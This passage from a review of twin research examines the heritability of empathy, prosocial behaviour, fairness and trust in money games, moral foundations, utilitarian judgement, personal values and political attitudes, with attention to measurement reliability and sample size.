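Knafo and colleagues then estimated a common empathy factor, which is what the child's two kinds of reaction to the two women have in common. Its heritability was zero at 14 and 20 months, 0.34 at 24 months and 0.47 at 36 months. The proportion of variance due to the shared environment fell from 0.69 at 14 months to 0.56, 0.30 and finally zero. The non-shared environment accounted for 0.31, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.53 of the variance at the same four ages.

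These figures are imprecise. At 24 months, the interval for heritability runs from zero to 0.74. The published results give no interval for the zero estimates at the younger ages, because the researchers dropped the genetic component from the model once it proved non-significant. Falconer's formula, applied to the average twin correlations, gives a heritability of 0.06 at 14 months and 0.28 at 36 months. For any one of the four measures, a study of this size would have a margin of error of about ±0.35, so this evidence alone does not firmly establish that heritability rises with age.

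The heritability of 0.47 describes variation in the common factor, not all the variation in what toddlers did. At 36 months the factor accounted for 40% of the variance in concern for the mother, but only 13% of the variance in concern for the examiner. When the researchers averaged all the scores instead of extracting a factor, the heritability at 36 months was 0.25. The average keeps some of the noise specific to each measure, which the factor leaves out.

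The children's rankings relative to one another were only weakly stable. Scores on the same measure correlated at about 0.29 from one visit to the next during the second year, and at 0.21 between 24 and 36 months. To explain this continuity, Knafo and colleagues fitted a model to the average scores of the 292 pairs with complete data.

| Age | Genetic share | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
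|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 20 months | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 36 months | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The same shared-environment influences were present throughout but gradually weakened, and no new ones appeared. Two thirds of the heritability at 24 months came from genetic influences already present at 20 months, and the remaining third came from new ones. The genetic influences that first appeared at 24 months accounted for all of the heritability at 36 months. The effects of the non-shared environment did not carry over from one age to the next, so they contributed only to change.

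Multiplying the paths in this model shows how much each source contributed to continuity in empathy. The shared environment accounts for all of the continuity between 14 and 20 months, about 70% between 20 and 24 months, and about half between 24 and 36 months. For most of the toddler period, then, family circumstances did more than genes to keep the same children more empathic than others.

### Parents' ratings from two to seven

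Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, had a far larger sample. Parents of 9,424 twin pairs rated how prosocial each child was at ages 2, 3, 4 and 7. From age 2 to age 7, the average genetic share rose from 0.32 to 0.61 and the average shared-environment share fell from 0.47 to 0.03. That leaves 0.21 for the non-shared environment at age 2 and 0.36 at age 7.

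Adding the shares back together shows roughly how alike the twins were. The correlation for identical twins would have been about 0.79 at age 2 and 0.64 at age 7. For fraternal twins, it would have fallen from about 0.63 to 0.34. As in Colorado, the heritability estimate rose because similarity fell more among fraternal twins than among identical twins. With thousands of pairs, chance cannot explain a change this large.

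The causes of continuity and change were also similar. Genetic influences helped children keep their rank relative to other children, but new genetic influences appeared as they grew and moved some of them up or down. The non-shared environment mostly produced change. The family influence that had made twins alike at age 2 had almost disappeared by age 7.

### Why heritability rises with age

Parents provide most of a toddler's surroundings, and her twin's are nearly the same. By age seven, she also has classmates, teachers and some choice about whom to play with. On this reading, heritability rises because children increasingly choose or provoke experiences that suit their existing tendencies, and the ACE model includes the effects of those experiences in its genetic estimate.

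Some evidence suggests that children provoke such experiences at home. For *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006), Knafo and Plomin asked the parents of 9,319 twin pairs how they felt about and disciplined each twin. Less prosocial children tended to have parents who felt more negatively about them and punished them more harshly. Knafo reports in *Longitudinal Israeli Study of Twins* (2006) that genetic factors explained a substantial part of this link. A child's inherited temperament may therefore make parents harsher, but the genetic overlap doesn't show whether that harshness then makes the child less helpful.

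Some genes may also begin to affect empathy only at a certain stage of development. Between 18 and 24 months, children learn to talk, to control their feelings and to distinguish another person's distress from their own. Genes that affect how fast a child learns to talk could have little effect on empathy scores at 14 months but a large effect once a high score requires asking the examiner whether she pinched her finger. The new genetic influences at 24 months fit this explanation and the first one equally well, because a twin model can't distinguish a gene that has just become active from one that was already active but has just begun to affect the child's surroundings. Knafo (2006) lists cognitive ability and temperament as possible sources of the new influences but doesn't settle the question.

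A less interesting possibility is that the raters changed. Comparing a mother's ratings at age 2 with a teacher's at age 7 would mix changes in the child with differences between the raters. Knafo and Plomin avoided this by using parents' ratings at every age, but the same parent may rate differently as the children grow. Parents of two-year-olds have had few chances to see how each twin treats other people, and may rate both according to a general belief that their children are sweet-natured. This would inflate the estimate for the shared environment, but the bias would shrink as parents learned more about each child.

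Parents' ratings probably don't explain the whole pattern, because the Colorado researchers also saw it with trained observers, each of whom scored only one twin in a pair. Their sample was too small to establish the trend by itself, while Knafo and Plomin had a large enough sample but relied on parents' ratings. Together, the two studies make it likely that the influence of the shared environment really does decline. They don't establish how much of the rise from 0.32 to 0.61 comes from changes in the children and how much comes from parents getting to know them better.

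### One prosocial disposition or several

Some children seem to be kind in every way, and psychologists have long argued about whether a general "prosocial personality" exists. In *The prosocial personality and its facets*, Knafo-Noam, Uzefovsky and colleagues (2015) asked the mothers of 183 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins 21 questions about each child. The researchers sorted the questions into five facets: sharing, helping, kindness (a positive outlook on others), empathic concern, and social concern (trying to make others feel better and get along). Correlations between the facets ranged from 0.39 to 0.57.

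A single factor fitted these correlations well. In the genetic analysis, which used 165 same-sex pairs, this factor had a heritability of 0.69, and the non-shared environment accounted for the rest. Each facet also had influences of its own. Sharing, for example, had a heritability of 0.67, of which about 0.40 came through the common factor and 0.27 came from genetic influences on sharing alone.

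| Facet, rated by mothers at age 7 | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Heritability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.76 (0.62–0.85) |
| Sharing | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.67 (0.50–0.78) |
| Social concern | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.56 (0.37–0.70) |
| Kindness | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.47 (0.22–0.75) |
| Helping | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.44 (0.18–0.64) |

Kindness was the only facet with an effect of the shared environment, which accounted for 35% of the variance. The kindness scale had only three questions. Knafo-Noam and colleagues suggest looking at influences that differ between families, such as religiosity, but they want to see the result replicated first.

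The fraternal correlations for the other facets are suspiciously low. Falconer's formula gives empathic concern a heritability of 1.16, which is impossible because heritability cannot exceed 1. Additive genes alone should make fraternal twins at least half as alike as identical twins, but here they are at most about a quarter as alike. Knafo-Noam and colleagues suggest non-additive genetic effects, and adding these improved the model for helping and empathic concern. But mothers who exaggerate the differences between fraternal twins would produce the same pattern, and the sample of 57 identical pairs is too small to distinguish the two explanations.

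The same habit could help create the general factor. A mother who thinks of one child as the nice one may give him high marks for sharing, comforting and everything else. Knafo-Noam and colleagues used a single reporter so that differences between reporters wouldn't affect the comparison between facets, but they acknowledge that this may account for some of the correlation among facets.

Other research gives less support to a single inherited disposition. In *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood*, van der Meulen, Wierenga and colleagues (2020) studied 243 pairs of Dutch twins aged 7 to 9, averaging the two parents' ratings where they had both. Prosocial behaviour and empathy correlated at 0.30, and the genetic correlation between them was only 0.25. Knafo-Noam and colleagues describe an earlier study of adults in which self-rated helpfulness and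 compassion shared genetic influences, but empathy was not heritable. The factor that Knafo-Noam and colleagues found may well be real, but the figure of 0.69 describes mothers' overall impressions of their children better than it describes any particular kind of behaviour.

### Ratings and observed acts

The researchers in Colorado also recorded whether each toddler did anything to help, such as patting the injured woman, fetching a bandage or hitting the clipboard that had pinched her. Heritability was low at every age: 0.17 at 14 months, zero at 20 months, 0.09 at 24 months and 0.24 (interval zero to 0.44) at 36 months. The non-shared environment accounted for 66% to 85% of the variance.

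The Dutch twins were studied at a later age. In their parents' ratings, prosocial behaviour had a heritability of 0.45, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.57, and no detectable effect of shared environment. Empathy had a heritability of 0.59 and a shared-environment share of 0.15. When children from the same group took part in an experiment in which they could compensate another person, neither genes nor the shared environment had a significant effect on their behaviour. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because parents report how a child behaves across many situations, while an experiment measures behaviour in only one.

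In the Colorado data, a child's concern for the examiner at home correlated with her concern in the laboratory at only 0.16 on average. The standard formula for combining two measurements gives their average a reliability of about 0.28. Even if every lasting difference between toddlers were genetic, the heritability of this score could hardly exceed 0.28. Identical twins correlated at about 0.23 on it, nearly as high as a score this unreliable allows. The reliability is low because toddlers react differently on different days, not because the scoring was careless. Observers agreed closely about what they saw on the tapes.

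Whether a child helps also depends on who needs help. At 36 months, 53% of the children helped their mother at least once, but only 18% helped the examiner. A shy child may feel sorry for a stranger but not help. At most ages, toddlers who showed more empathy were somewhat more likely to help, but this link came mainly from the non-shared environment. It may reflect little more than the child's mood at the time or how convincingly the adult acted.

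Low heritability for observed acts may therefore be compatible with a heritable disposition that shows up only over many occasions. But parents' ratings have problems that can overstate heritability. The Dutch mothers and fathers agreed only moderately about the same child's empathy, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.43 in the two halves of the sample. Averaging two such ratings gives a reliability of about 0.57. Yet the average ratings of identical twins correlated at 0.75, higher than expected if the ratings measured only what both parents could see.

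The most likely explanation is that each parent has a personal view of the twins and applies it to both of them. If parents do this more when they know that the twins are identical, heritability estimates will be too high. A less troubling explanation is that children behave differently with each parent, and that identical twins do so in the same way. Researchers could test which explanation is right by observing the same children on many separate days and adding up the results, but that would be expensive. Until someone does it, the best guess is that the heritability of a child's usual helpfulness lies between the figures for single acts and those for parents' ratings.

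### Questionnaires and money games for adults

The best-known study of altruism in adults is *Altruism and aggression* by Rushton, Fulker and colleagues (1986). British twins reported how often they had done things like giving to charity or helping a stranger. The altruism scores of 296 identical pairs correlated at 0.53 and those of 179 same-sex fraternal pairs at 0.25. Falconer's formula gives a heritability of 0.56, with an interval from about 0.24 to 0.88. When the researchers fitted a model instead, they estimated the genetic share at about half and found virtually no effect of the shared environment. Heritable differences in how people describe themselves could raise this estimate, and so could twins' influence on each other's habits, as Card and colleagues found with twins who worked at the same firm.

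Economists use games with real money to avoid relying on self-report. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject very unequal offers, giving up money to punish unfairness. Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007) had twins from the Swedish Twin Registry play this game; Discover reports a sample of 329 pairs. They estimated that additive genetic effects accounted for more than 40% of the variation in which offers people rejected, and that the shared environment played a very modest role.

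In Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes*, Cesarini said that one fraternal twin's behaviour did not predict the other's at all. An additive heritability of 0.40 should produce a correlation of about 0.20 between fraternal twins, so either the genetic effects are partly non-additive or chance made these pairs look less alike than they are. Wallace and colleagues also warn, in a passage quoted in *The Ultimatum Game* (2007), a blog post about the study, that heritability concerns variation around an average. It is not direct evidence of how a sense of fairness evolved.

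A newer study of the same game, *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* (2024), estimated what each twin considered a fair offer at the start and how quickly that standard changed with experience. In a model without the shared environment, the initial standard had a heritability of 0.41, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.59. In the full model, the interval ran from 0.01 to 0.59, and the shared environment could have accounted for up to 0.41 of the variance. For the speed of learning from human players' offers, heritability was 0.25 in the full model and 0.36 in the model without the shared environment.

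The researchers also estimated heritability only for measures on which identical twins were noticeably more alike than fraternal twins. This makes the average estimate too high, because in a small sample some measures will show a large gap by chance, and these are the ones that were included.

Generosity and trust show smaller genetic effects in games. In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009) attributed about 20% of the variation in giving and in risk taking to genetic differences. In 2008, Cesarini and colleagues studied Swedish and American twins in the trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. They estimated that sending and returning were each 10% to 20% heritable.

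In a public goods game, players choose how much of their own money to put into a common pot. Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, found small genetic effects here too, though they were larger when players knew that the others had contributed a lot. Inherited differences may matter more when players are choosing whether to repay others' generosity or take advantage of it than when they have to guess what others will do.

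Small changes to a task can reverse the result. In *Trust is heritable, whereas distrust is not*, female twins decided either how much of their own money to send to another player or how much of the other player's money to take. Genetic differences, but not the shared environment, partly explained how much they sent. The shared environment, but not genetic differences, partly explained how much they took. In *Delay discounting in adolescence depends on whom you wait for* (2024), teenage twins chose between sooner and later rewards for themselves, a friend or a stranger. Overall, the estimates were zero for heritability and 0.37 for the shared environment, but the interval for heritability extended to 0.50, so the study can't rule out a large genetic effect.

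Survey results on trust differ even more. Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma (2014), in *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust*, found almost no genetic effect in a population-based sample of 1,012 people. Wootton, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents*, studied more than 7,000 British adolescents and estimated a broad-sense heritability of 57% for trust in people generally and 51% for trust in friends. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Age might explain it, since adolescents may answer such questions mainly from temperament while adults have had longer to learn whom to trust, but nobody has shown this.

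Norwegian researchers have since studied which other traits go with trust and altruism. In *Attachment and political personality are heritable and distinct systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,987 twins and found that trust and altruism share some genetic influences with attachment, the way people relate to those close to them. Trust and altruism also had a separate genetic link with attitudes to authority and to inequality between groups. If both links are real, two people can inherit a tendency to altruism for different reasons, such as feeling secure with others or disliking hierarchy. This further weakens the idea of a single inherited disposition to be kind.

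### Which contrasts hold up

The table gives the main estimates side by side. A dash means that the share has no separate estimate here.

| Study | Measure | Age | Sample | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramson and colleagues | Emotional empathy | Various | 13 studies | 0.48 | – | – |
| Abramson and colleagues | Cognitive empathy | Various | 15 studies | 0.27 | 0.12 (tests only) | – |
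| Knafo and colleagues | Observed empathy, common factor | 14 months | 409 pairs | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Knafo and colleagues | Observed empathy, common factor | 36 months | 409 pairs | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Knafo and colleagues | Observed helping | 36 months | 409 pairs | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Knafo and Plomin | Prosocial behaviour, parents' ratings | 2 years | 9,424 pairs | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
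| Knafo and Plomin | Prosocial behaviour, parents' ratings | 7 years | 9,424 pairs | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| Knafo-Noam and colleagues | General prosociality, mothers' ratings | 7 years | 165 pairs | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| van der Meulen and colleagues | Prosocial behaviour, parents' ratings | 7–9 years | 243 pairs | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| van der Meulen and colleagues | Empathy, parents' ratings | 7–9 years | 243 pairs | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
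| Rushton and colleagues | Altruism, self-report | Adults | 573 pairs | about 0.50 | about 0 | about 0.50 |
| Wallace and colleagues | Rejecting unfair offers | Adults | 329 pairs | over 0.40 | very small | – |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Giving in an experiment | Adults | Swedish twins | about 0.20 | – | – |

The best-supported contrast is the decline in the shared environment's effect during early childhood. It appears in a very large sample and under two methods with different weaknesses, and separate studies of seven- to nine-year-olds also find little shared-environment effect for most measures. Exceptions include kindness in the Israeli study, recognising emotions, and children's donations to charity in a 2010 study that Knafo-Noam and colleagues mention.

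The difference between ratings and single acts is also fairly well supported, since it appears both between studies and among children from the same Dutch group. It is still unclear how much of it comes from noisy experiments and how much from biased parents. A good number of studies find that emotional empathy is more heritable than cognitive empathy, but the gap could shrink considerably if researchers measured both in the same way and equally well.

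Comparisons between the money games are much weaker. The estimates of 0.41 for fairness and 0.20 for giving are weak evidence that fairness is more heritable, because the interval for fairness extends down to 0.18 even after the researchers dropped the shared environment from the model. The samples are also small, and each game records only a few choices per person. Even identical twins raised in the same home often differ in whether they help someone who seems to be in pain.

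## Reading the twin evidence on moral judgement and personal values

Twin researchers disagree far more about moral judgement than about empathy. Two groups used short versions of the same questionnaire. One found little evidence that concern for loyalty, authority and purity is heritable, while the other estimated the heritability of what these three concerns have in common at 66%. Much of the gap comes from how many questions the twins answered and how the researchers analysed the answers.

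### Moral foundations and the first twin test

The dispute is about moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. They proposed that people everywhere are born ready to react to harm, cheating, betrayal of the group, defiance of authority, and degrading or impure acts. Cultures build their different moralities on the five matching foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers often call care and fairness "individualising", because they protect individuals, and the other three "binding", because they hold groups together. The prediction that the foundations are heritable rests on a further claim, that people differ by temperament in how strongly they react. Innateness alone wouldn't make the foundations heritable, just as it doesn't make having two arms heritable.

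*Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (Smith, Alford and colleagues, 2017) tested moral foundations theory on Australian twins surveyed in about 2008 and again in about 2010. If the foundations are inherited dispositions, people's scores should stay fairly stable over two years, and identical twins' scores should be more alike than fraternal twins'. Instead, scores changed substantially between the surveys, and there was little evidence that they were heritable. In *Ideology Justifies Morality* (2019), a post on the American Journal of Political Science website, two of the researchers recalled that the result came "to our own considerable surprise". The twins' political attitudes had been more stable than their moral foundations.

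In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt published his review of an earlier version of the paper, written at another journal's request. He praised the design but argued that the researchers had barely measured moral foundations. Their first survey had ten questions on them, two for each foundation, while they measured ideology with 23. He compared this to recording one mountain with his eight-year-old son's drawings and another with photographs. If both were recorded the same way again two years later, the first mountain would seem to have changed a great deal and the second hardly at all.

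To show how much reliability the short scales lose, Haidt used answers from 28,596 people who had completed the original 40 questions. Average reliability was 0.74 for scales with six questions per foundation, 0.71 with four, and 0.53 with the two that Smith and colleagues used in 2008. Haidt and his colleagues had left three of Smith and colleagues' ten questions out of the standard questionnaire because they did not improve its reliability.

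With a reliability of 0.53, a study would estimate a true heritability of 0.40 at about 0.21. With 500 pairs of each kind, the margin of error on an estimate that small is about ±0.24, so researchers could easily fail to detect it. Low reliability also makes people's morals look less stable than they are. If the 2008 scales had a reliability of 0.53 and the 2010 scales 0.71, the scores of people whose morals had not changed at all would correlate at only about 0.61.

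Smith and colleagues defended their short scales by showing that, in a larger dataset, scores on them correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores on the 20-question version. But the questions in the short scales make up half of those in the longer ones, so some correlation is inevitable. Haidt generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of the first two correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four. The lowest correlations that Smith and colleagues reported are therefore no higher than random numbers would produce, though 0.88 is clearly higher.

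Haidt has an interest in defending his own theory and questionnaire, but his figures undermine the finding about stability. They weaken the finding about heritability less, because the second survey used the 20-question version, which he accepts as the shortest usable one. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) reanalysed the data, deliberately trying to raise the heritability estimates. They ignored the division into five foundations and dropped every question on which fraternal twins were at least as alike as identical twins. Heritability was still at most 0.14 for the ten-question version and 0.24 for the 20-question version. Models with no genetic effects fitted just as well, but this comparison is a weak test of whether genes matter.

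The longer questionnaire gave a higher figure, as expected if Haidt's objection is right. If the 20-question scores in this reanalysis had a reliability of about 0.71, correcting for noise would raise the heritability estimate from 0.24 to 0.34. That is still well below the average for human traits, even though the procedure was designed to favour heritability.

Haidt also concedes that many of the questions measure attitudes that people build on the foundations, rather than the foundations themselves. Twin studies using the questionnaire are therefore weaker evidence for or against the theory. If the answers turn out to be heritable, twins may be inheriting something other than moral foundations.

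### The common pathway model

Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached a very different answer from two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They estimated heritability at 49% for a broad individualising factor, 66% for a binding factor, and 40% for a general factor behind all moral concerns. They used a common pathway model, in which genes and environments affect a hidden factor, which in turn affects scores on several scales.

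Suppose loyalty, authority and purity scores all correlate with each other at 0.49. The model explains this with a hidden factor that correlates at 0.70 with each scale, since 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The factor then accounts for 49% of the variance in each scale, and the other 51% is specific to that scale.

Researchers then correlate one twin's score on one scale with the other twin's score on a different scale, such as loyalty in one twin and authority in the other. Suppose these correlations are 0.294 for identical twins and 0.147 for fraternal twins. Dividing both by 0.49 gives the correlations between twins on the factor itself, 0.60 and 0.30. Falconer's formulas then give A = 0.60, C = 0 and E = 0.40.

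The model also splits the 51% that is specific to each scale into its own A, C and E. Random error goes into this specific E. If a woman misreads a question about loyalty, her loyalty score will be wrong, but her authority score and her sister's answers will be unaffected. The factor contains only what the scales have in common, so it leaves this error out.

If everything specific to the three scales is error, the heritability of a single scale in this example is 0.49 × 0.60, or 0.29. In the same twins, the average of the three scales has a heritability of 0.45, because averaging cancels some of the error, and the factor has a heritability of 0.60. By the same arithmetic, a binding factor with a heritability of 0.66 would give only about 0.32 for a single scale. So part of the conflict between Zakharin and Bates's estimates and those of Smith and colleagues disappears once both refer to the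 same quantity, whether a single scale, an average or a factor.

A factor also leaves out some real differences. Someone may respect authority but think that worrying about purity is silly, and in the model that opinion is specific to a scale. The 66% figure therefore doesn't apply to people's views on authority, or on any other single foundation. Zakharin and Bates are also cautious about the individual foundations, because their abbreviated questionnaires may have left them unable to separate one from another. In their abstract they list genetic effects specific to care, fairness and purity, but in their discussion they count three of the five specific effects as non-significant.

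Factors can also retain error that they are supposed to remove. Part of the questionnaire asks how relevant various considerations are to deciding right and wrong, and Haidt found that some people rate everything as highly relevant. That habit makes all the scales correlate, so it becomes part of the general factor. In an earlier paper, *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin, Bates and Jonason (2021) themselves labelled this factor "general/acquiescence". Acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with whatever a questionnaire proposes. The 40% heritability of "general morality" could therefore be partly the heritability of choosing high numbers.

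A newer twin study, summarised by Health & Medicine Week (2024), used a different list of seven moral domains: family, group, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and property. Its results point to several heritable mechanisms, but the heritability of the general factor was not significant, and the researchers thought this factor might reflect response bias. These studies give little support to the idea of a single inherited tendency to be moral.

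### German twins and the influence of the family

In 2017, German researchers presented separate estimates for each foundation, based on 102 identical and 171 fraternal twin pairs. They too used hidden factors to remove measurement error. A dash marks a share they did not report.

| Foundation | Genetic share | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.76 | – | 0.21 |
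| Fairness | 0.44 | – | 0.50 |
| Loyalty | – | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Authority | – | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Purity | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

In this sample, genetic differences mattered for care and fairness, while the family environment mattered for loyalty and authority. The loyalty and authority results agree with Smith and colleagues, but the overall pattern contradicts Zakharin and Bates, who found the binding factor more heritable than the individualizing factor. In the German data, the shared environment accounted for most of the overlap among the binding foundations.

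The German sample is too small to settle the question. With this many pairs, and correlations of about 0.50 and 0.30, estimates from Falconer's formula have a margin of error of about ±0.40, and correcting for unreliability widens it. The contrast between care and authority is large enough to take seriously, but the exact division of purity into three parts is too uncertain to rely on.

Parents' resemblance to each other may also explain some of the shared-environment effect, because couples tend to be at least moderately alike in how much they value tradition and conformity. A real family influence is just as easy to imagine, since parents can take both twins to the same church or teach them both to stand for the national anthem.

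### Dilemmas, utilitarian thinking and stages of reasoning

Smith and Hatemi also used moral dilemmas, in which participants judge whether someone may do harm for a greater good, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. Psychologists who favour dual process theory use such cases to set a quick emotional reaction against slower reasoning about consequences. Smith and Hatemi found consistent and statistically significant evidence that responses to the dilemmas were heritable.

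The result is especially informative because Smith and Hatemi had also worked on the negative study of moral foundations. They had questioned the heritability of moral judgement, but found it when they asked about particular cases. The questionnaire was therefore probably at least partly responsible for the earlier result. The new finding doesn't restore support for moral foundations theory, though, because a heritable reaction to pushing a man off a bridge is weak evidence that concerns about loyalty or purity are heritable.

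Answers to moral dilemmas can be hard to interpret, because a person may approve of sacrificing one to save five either because she cares equally about all six or because harming people doesn't bother her much. Kahane, Everett and colleagues therefore wrote the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separates these two sides of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Five questions measure impartial beneficence, for example whether it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. The other four measure instrumental harm, for example whether one may torture an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. People with more empathic concern tend to endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm.

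*Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that the psychologist Timothy Bates gave this scale to 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from Brisbane. He estimated heritability at 58% for impartial beneficence and 42% for instrumental harm, with almost no effect of the shared environment. The overall heritability of 52% for "utilitarian inclination" averages these two tendencies, although the genetic influences on them were largely separate.

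If all these twins took part in pairs, there were about 220 identical and 314 fraternal pairs. Each heritability estimate from Falconer's formula would then have a margin of error of roughly ±0.3, and the study could easily miss a modest effect of the shared environment. The evidence that both tendencies are heritable is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that impartial beneficence is the more heritable of the two.

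An older tradition in psychology studies how people justify their judgements. Lawrence Kohlberg described stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment, through meeting other people's expectations, to applying general principles. Two people can give opposite answers to a dilemma and still be at the same stage. Twin research offers little evidence on whether these stages are heritable. When Smith and Hatemi reviewed the field in 2020, they counted only one published direct test of whether moral judgement is heritable, which was the study of moral foundations. A heritability estimate for stages would also be hard to interpret, because a high score requires putting reasons into words, and verbal ability is heritable.

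### Personal values in children and their parents

Twin studies of Schwartz's basic values give more consistent results. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) studied 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, along with 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. All participants completed a version of Schwartz's questionnaire that uses descriptions of people. The researchers subtracted each participant's average rating from their scores. This prevented a habit of choosing high numbers from making twins look alike, as it can with the moral foundations questionnaire.

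| Value | Heritability | Heritability corrected for unreliability | Environment shared by twins, apart from parents' influence | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Benevolence | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Conformity | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Stimulation | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Power | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
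| Hedonism | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Security | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

The estimates were higher for two broad dimensions that combine several values. Heritability was 0.47 for self-transcendence versus self-enhancement (concern for others versus power and success) and 0.41 for openness to change versus conservation (novelty and independence versus order and restraint). As with moral foundations, combining scales raises the heritability estimate because it reduces noise.

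Kandler and colleagues included parents in their study, so they could test whether children take on their parents' values by growing up with them. If genes were the only link, a child's correlation with either parent would be about half the additive heritability, or slightly more if the parents resembled each other. The average heritability was 0.26, so the expected correlation is about 0.13. The observed correlations average about 0.12, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to parents' example. In the full model, the influence of parents' values on their children accounted for about 1% of the variance on average.

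Parents may still affect what their children value despite this result. Both generations ranked power last and benevolence at or near the top. If nearly all parents teach their children to be kind, they may lead children in general to value kindness more without making one family's children differ from another's. The study also can't show whether children grow more like their parents later, because the children were about nine and the parents mostly around forty.

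Benevolence correlated at 0.45 for identical twins, but only at 0.12 for same-sex fraternal twins and 0.09 for opposite-sex pairs. The fraternal correlations are too low to be explained by additive genetic effects alone. The same was true of the Israeli mothers' ratings of prosocial behaviour, but here the children rated themselves, which makes non-additive genetic effects more plausible. Fraternal twins may also define themselves in contrast to each other, which could lower their correlations.

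Other studies of children partly agree. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, by Knafo and Spinath, reports the first twin study of children's values, which found both genetic and environmental influences in 271 German pairs. *Are Values Learned or Inherited?* (Americans for BGU, 2017) describes a study by Florina Uzefovsky, Ariel Knafo-Noam and Anna Döring that found genetic influences on self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation, but attributed openness to change to the family environment. The result for openness is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's scheme, in which openness and conservation are opposite ends of one dimension, or with the German estimates, in which the family environment had no effect on that dimension.

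Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond culture and the family*, reviewed the twin studies of values and found that the shared environment generally had weaker effects. The non-shared environment contributed to every value.

### Agreement between questionnaires and between research groups

Concern for other people is the part of morality with the most consistent evidence of heritability. Genetic differences contributed to variation in care among German teenagers and adults, impartial beneficence among Australians, benevolence among German children, and self-transcendence in the study by Uzefovsky and her colleagues. The researchers used several questionnaires, and those who reported heritability estimates for these traits put them between 0.40 and 0.76. The study by Smith and colleagues is the main exception, and its two-question scales could reasonably explain at least some of the difference.

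These results may not come from a single inherited disposition to care. In the German sample of teenagers and adults, people who valued self-transcendence also tended to put more moral weight on care and fairness, but the correlation was only 0.28 and came entirely from environmental influences. The tendency to value other people's welfare can apparently be inherited separately from the tendency to condemn those who harm it.

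Estimates of genetic influence on loyalty, authority and tradition vary widely between studies. Smith and colleagues found little genetic influence, the German researchers found family influence, and Zakharin and Bates found high heritability. Results from German children don't resolve the disagreement, since conformity was modestly heritable and security not at all. Partner choice also matters more for these values than for benevolence. Kandler and colleagues found that mothers' and fathers' values correlated at 0.18 for conformity and 0.24 for security, but at only 0.03 for benevolence. Studies that ignore this similarity between partners will tend to overstate the influence of the shared environment on conservative values, while getting benevolence about right.

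There is also less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. Bates worked on both the Australian study and the common pathway study, which gave high heritabilities for moral judgement. Spinath worked on both studies of German children, which used the same questionnaire at the same ages and may include some of the same families. Knafo-Noam worked on one of the German studies, the study with Uzefovsky, and the review, so he was partly reviewing his own research.

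All the research groups agree that the non-shared environment has a large influence. It still accounts for about half of the variance in personal values after correction for unreliability, and for more than 60% of the variance in loyalty and authority in the German sample. Identical nine-year-old twins raised together often disagree about how much it matters to help the people around them.

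## Reading the twin evidence on political and social attitudes

Twin research on political attitudes is older than that on moral judgement and has much larger samples. Nearly all of it points to some genetic influence. Researchers disagree more about what the family environment contributes, which is hard to measure because spouses resemble each other much more in politics than in most other traits.

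### Opinions and party labels

Nick Martin, an Australian geneticist who mainly studied disease, published the founding study with colleagues in 1986. Pincock, in *Are politics in your DNA?*, says it included more than 4,500 pairs of twins. In the Australian part of the study, twins answered 50 questions, and the conservatism scores of identical twins correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women, according to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*. Martin and colleagues also used data on spouses.

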